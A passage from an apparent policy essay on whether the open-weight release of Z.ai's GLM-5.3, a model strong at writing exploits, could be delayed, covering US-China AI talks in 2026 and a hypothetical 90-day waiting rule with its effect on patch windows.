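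Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The experience is also a weak argument for publishing each stronger model immediately. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation, and it would have remained available if Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3 until the winter. Defenders who need a private model to read logs can often use an older one, while attackers gain most from the newest model for writing exploits. Delaying the release of the strongest weights by several months would therefore hurt defenders less than the general case for openness implies, though small teams hunting for subtle flaws would have to wait for the better model.

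### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The Chinese government can order a Chinese developer to delay a release, and it already has much of the review process it would need. Before offering a model to the public in China, a company must submit it to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it complies with content rules. Officials could add a test of the model's hacking ability. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes scenarios in which Beijing does this after an alarming release or sets up its own version of Project Glasswing. No hacking test requirement delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

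After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that month. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

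Nothing announced so far would govern the release of a model like GLM-5.3. A promise about military decisions does not apply to a private company publishing weights. The incident channel could carry a warning that a dangerous release was coming, but neither government has announced a duty to give one. The "guardrails" have not been written down, so the term could mean almost anything.

A useful rule would have to specify the hacking tests, who runs them and the length of a waiting period. Suppose both countries had required 90 days between a model's announcement and the publication of its weights, with software maintainers getting access at the start. Z.ai could not have published GLM-5.3's weights before 12 November, which would have lengthened the head start on exploit writing from 143 days to 219, provided nobody else released an equivalent model first. If users take about 90 days to install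 a patch, maintainers would have had 129 days instead of 53 to release patches that users could install before the head start ended.

China would have reasons to accept such a rule. Z.ai's partners found flaws in Windows and Android, which Chinese companies and households use too. But the rule would burden Chinese developers more than American ones, because Chinese developers publish their best models, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. Washington is also making an agreement harder to reach. In August, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose between the American and Chinese camps in AI. Officials in Beijing could easily see a request to delay open weights as another attempt to hold their companies back.
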